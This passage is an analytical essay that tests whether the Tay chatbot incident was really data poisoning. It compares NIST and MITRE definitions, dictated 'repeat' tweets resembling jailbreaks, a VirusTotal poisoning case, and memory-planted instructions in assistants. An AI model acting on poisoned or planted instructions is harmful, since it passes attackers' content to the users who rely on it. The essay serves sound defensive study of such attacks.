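The *Case Studies Page* includes two cases that suggest what one based on Microsoft's inside knowledge would look like. In both, Microsoft's security staff tested the company's own products. The page names Microsoft under "Reported by" and gives "None" under "Source", because the company was describing its own work. The Tay case has no "Reported by" line and cites Lee and IEEE Spectrum. Another version of the page, which looks like an earlier draft because it has a spelling mistake that this one corrects, cites only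 Lee for the Tay case.

Microsoft's staff may have known more than they could publish, and the company's 2016 conference page also described Tay's learning capabilities as corrupted by trolls. But someone who had only read the press coverage could have written everything in the ATLAS entry, so Microsoft's involvement adds little to the entry's value as evidence.

### What poisoning requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes standard definitions for this field in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The report defines poisoning as an attack in which an adversary interferes with a model during training, and data poisoning as the form in which the adversary controls part of the training data. Microsoft similarly defines data poisoning for its own engineers as "corrupting the training data".

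For Tay, this means that an attacker's text must have entered the data Tay learned from and changed what Tay did afterwards. MITRE's definition of *Poison Training Data*, which the third step of the Tay entry uses, likewise describes a weakness that an attacker plants in the data and that takes effect later.

The first condition is slightly awkward to apply to Tay because of its probable design. Vassilev and colleagues define training as the stage at which a model learns its parameters, which include a neural network's weights. If Tay was a retrieval chatbot, an attacker could have changed its replies by getting a sentence into its store, without changing any weights. On a strict reading, this might not count as training. But the result for the next user would be the same, and Vassilev and colleagues apply the term to systems that keep updating while people use them, so it seems reasonable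 to treat Tay's store of replies as training data.

A dictated tweet alone does not meet either condition, because Tay would give the next user the same answers as before. A better description is NIST's term for an attack on generative AI that a user carries out through ordinary messages, a "direct prompting attack." NIST calls it a "jailbreak" if it is meant to get around restrictions on what the system may output. The user who dictated an antisemitic remark that Tay had just declined to make was doing something very close to a jailbreak. He would have poisoned Tay as well only if the software had saved the sentence and used it again.

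Replies produced by rules and templates also don't meet the definition of data poisoning. If a template turned one user's claim about the September 11 attacks into "Okay… jews did 9/11", the user supplied the words without changing the template.

Toxic pre-launch data counts as poisoning only if someone planted it. People who abused Jews or feminists on Twitter in 2014 were not targeting Tay, which did not yet exist. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no adversary, so this would more accurately be called bad data.

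There is no sign that anyone planted text for Tay before the launch, though in principle someone could have. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute's report on data poisoning, lists 2023 attacks involving Wikipedia and LAION, a huge public collection of captioned images. Such attacks work because developers gather training data from places that outsiders can edit or control.

Reuse would meet both conditions, provided the user who supplied the text meant to corrupt Tay. In the earlier pizza bot example, insults from 30 people changed the answer that a stranger received. Because the change affected only one subject, it would resemble what Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, which alters a model's output on only a small number of chosen inputs.

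The intention to poison Tay is well documented. The 8chan user who asked others to help "educate" Tay was trying to poison it. Part of what happened on 23 March can therefore fairly be called attempted data poisoning, but calling it successful requires evidence that the text these users sent Tay reached other users.

### How the claim spread

Vassilev and colleagues claim more than their own definition justifies. They call Tay the first example of a real-world poisoning attack and say it was "updated in real-time based on user interactions". They cite Nisos' *Building Trustworthy AI* (2024), an article by a security company, for their account of Tay. Nisos mentions Tay in one line, alongside attacks on Gmail's spam filter, as a demonstration of the practical risks of poisoning. That line does not explain how Tay worked or identify any poisoned data.

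A better example of data poisoning involves VirusTotal, a service for sharing and checking suspicious files. Somebody uploaded many altered copies of one piece of ransomware, a program that locks people's files and demands payment. According to the *Case Studies Page*, several security companies then began to classify these files as that ransomware, even though most of them would not run. Investigators at the security company McAfee described both the planted data and a change in how other systems behaved. Tay received many hostile messages, but there is no documented change that they caused.

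Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) give the plainest statement of the claim that Tay learned what users dictated. In *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, which went online as a preprint in 2025, they write that Tay would "not only parrot the phrase" but also learn it and add it to its vocabulary. They give no source for that sentence. Their nearest citation, in the previous paragraph, is to a 2019 ZDNet article and supports only the broader statement that Tay could learn from conversations.

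They also write that Tay retrained itself every time a new conversation entered its database, citing Neff and Nagy. But Neff and Nagy described a search of stored conversations, which needs no retraining.

Rivas and colleagues print a useful table of four tweets, with their times, as examples of what Tay wrote while it was learning. They say that Tay went from finding humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", but in their table those two tweets are almost twelve and a half hours apart.

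The times also need converting. The table dates the last three tweets to between 8:59 and 11:45 on the morning of 24 March, when Tay was already offline in the United States. All four fit into Tay's 16 hours only if the clock was about 12 hours ahead of New York, as clocks in China were. On that assumption, the order of events in Eastern time was:

| Eastern time, 23 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:32 am | Tay calls humans "super cool" |
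| About 7:55 pm | Instructions for the repeat command appear on /pol/ |
| 8:59 pm | Tay tells two users that it hates everybody |
| 11:41 pm | Tay wishes death on feminists |
| 11:45 pm | Tay praises Hitler and expresses hatred of Jews |

The three hostile tweets all came after the instructions. That timing fits users dictating some of them, but it also fits Tay learning from abuse all day, or receiving nastier questions in the evening. Rivas and colleagues do not print the messages Tay was answering, so the progression in these four tweets is not evidence of learning, although it looks like it when they appear side by side.

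Teachers and professional bodies have since repeated the claim that Tay was a case of data poisoning. Tay is an example in ISACA's *Subverting AI's Intellect*, written for people who manage and audit computer systems, and in an open textbook, eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*. INSS puts it first in its list of prominent real-world cases. Supporting the claim would require an example of a dictated sentence that Tay later sent to somebody else, and none of MITRE, Vassilev and colleagues, or Rivas and colleagues gives one. Readers may still take the claim for an established finding because it appears in so many places.

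### Different causes, different repairs

The label also matters to anyone who has to fix such a bot, since the remedy depends on the cause.

| Repair | Dictated tweets | Hateful pre-launch data | Hateful text stored from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the repeat command | Stops them | No effect | Closes one way in, but leaves what is already stored |
| Clean the pre-launch data | No effect | Removes whatever the cleaners find | No effect |
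| Delay or review what the bot learns from users | No effect | No effect | Keeps much of it out in future |
| Go back to the copy from launch morning | No effect | No effect | Removes all of it |

Removing the command would have been the easiest of these fixes. If it was a single hand-written rule, an engineer could have deleted it in minutes. Cleaning the data is slower and never quite complete, because a phrase like "it was made up" is offensive only as an answer to certain questions.

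Rivas and colleagues recommend better filters on user input and a launch on a more closely moderated site, such as GitHub or Stack Overflow. These measures make sense if Tay learned from its users, but they would do less about the repeat command. More polite users would have abused the command less often, but one rude user could still have made Tay post anything that got past the filters.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* advises engineers whose systems do learn from the public to assume that somebody has poisoned their data, to track where each piece came from, and to be able to detect malicious entries and recover from them. If Tay stored users' sentences, such records would have let Microsoft delete everything added after the trolls arrived and keep the rest.

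With good records, Microsoft could also have found out which repair Tay needed. If its engineers had kept one copy of Tay from the morning of 23 March and another from midnight, they could have turned off any further learning in both and asked each 100 times whether the Holocaust happened. Even if a copy denied it only 5 percent of the time, they would have had a better than 99 percent chance of seeing at least one denial.

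If only the midnight copy denied the Holocaust, something must have changed during the day, and the engineers would have to rule out their own adjustments before blaming the users. If both copies denied it, the cause was there before the public arrived, and restricting what Tay learned from users would not have helped. Microsoft has not published such a comparison.

Many AI assistants now have a memory that keeps information between conversations, so there is less doubt that text can persist in them. In 2026 Microsoft reported on instructions that outsiders plant in that memory to influence an assistant's later answers. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* treats this as a separate technique from poisoning training data. Retraining the model would leave the planted instruction in place, so somebody has to find it and delete it from the memory.
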